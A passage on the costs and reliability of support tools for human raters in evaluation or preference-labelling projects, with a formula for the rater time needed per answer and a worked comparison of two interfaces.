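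Support for raters is more worthwhile in long projects because its fixed costs are spread over more judgements. In the mental-health benchmark, preparation added about $0.81 to the cost of each judgement. The same preparation would add about $0.08 if there were ten times as many judgements. Raters also have more time to drift in long projects, so exemplars and reference examples seem likely to help more, though this too is an inference. In a 20-minute task, raters may finish before they have learned to use a complex interface.

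Aids to consistency probably help absolute scores more than comparisons, since a comparison already cancels the rater's offset and drift. This is an inference, although benchmark letters reduced differences in severity between essay markers. Some aids may still be worthwhile for comparisons. FARPLS made people more self-consistent, but labelling took 39% longer. Groupwise comparison produced 87% more preferences in the same time, though each preference was probably less useful.

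A pilot can replace many of these inferences with numbers. Published studies seldom provide them, because they tend to report either time or reliability. Recall support added no noticeable time for films, for example, but that experiment did not measure consistency, while the EASL experiments counted ratings without comparing how long they took. The developer can have two similar groups rate the same answers with different interfaces, then calculate for each:

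rater time needed = time per rating × (1 − r) / r

This is the time needed to bring an answer's average score to a reliability of 0.5. For any other target, both results change by the same factor. Suppose a rating takes 120 seconds with the quick interface and has a reliability of 0.4, while a rating with the slower interface takes 150 seconds and has a reliability of 0.5. The quick interface then needs 180 seconds per answer and the slower one needs 150, which is 17% less time. If the slower interface shows every rater the same example or suggestion, the pilot should also include answers with known faults, to check that raters aren't just agreeing on the same mistakes.
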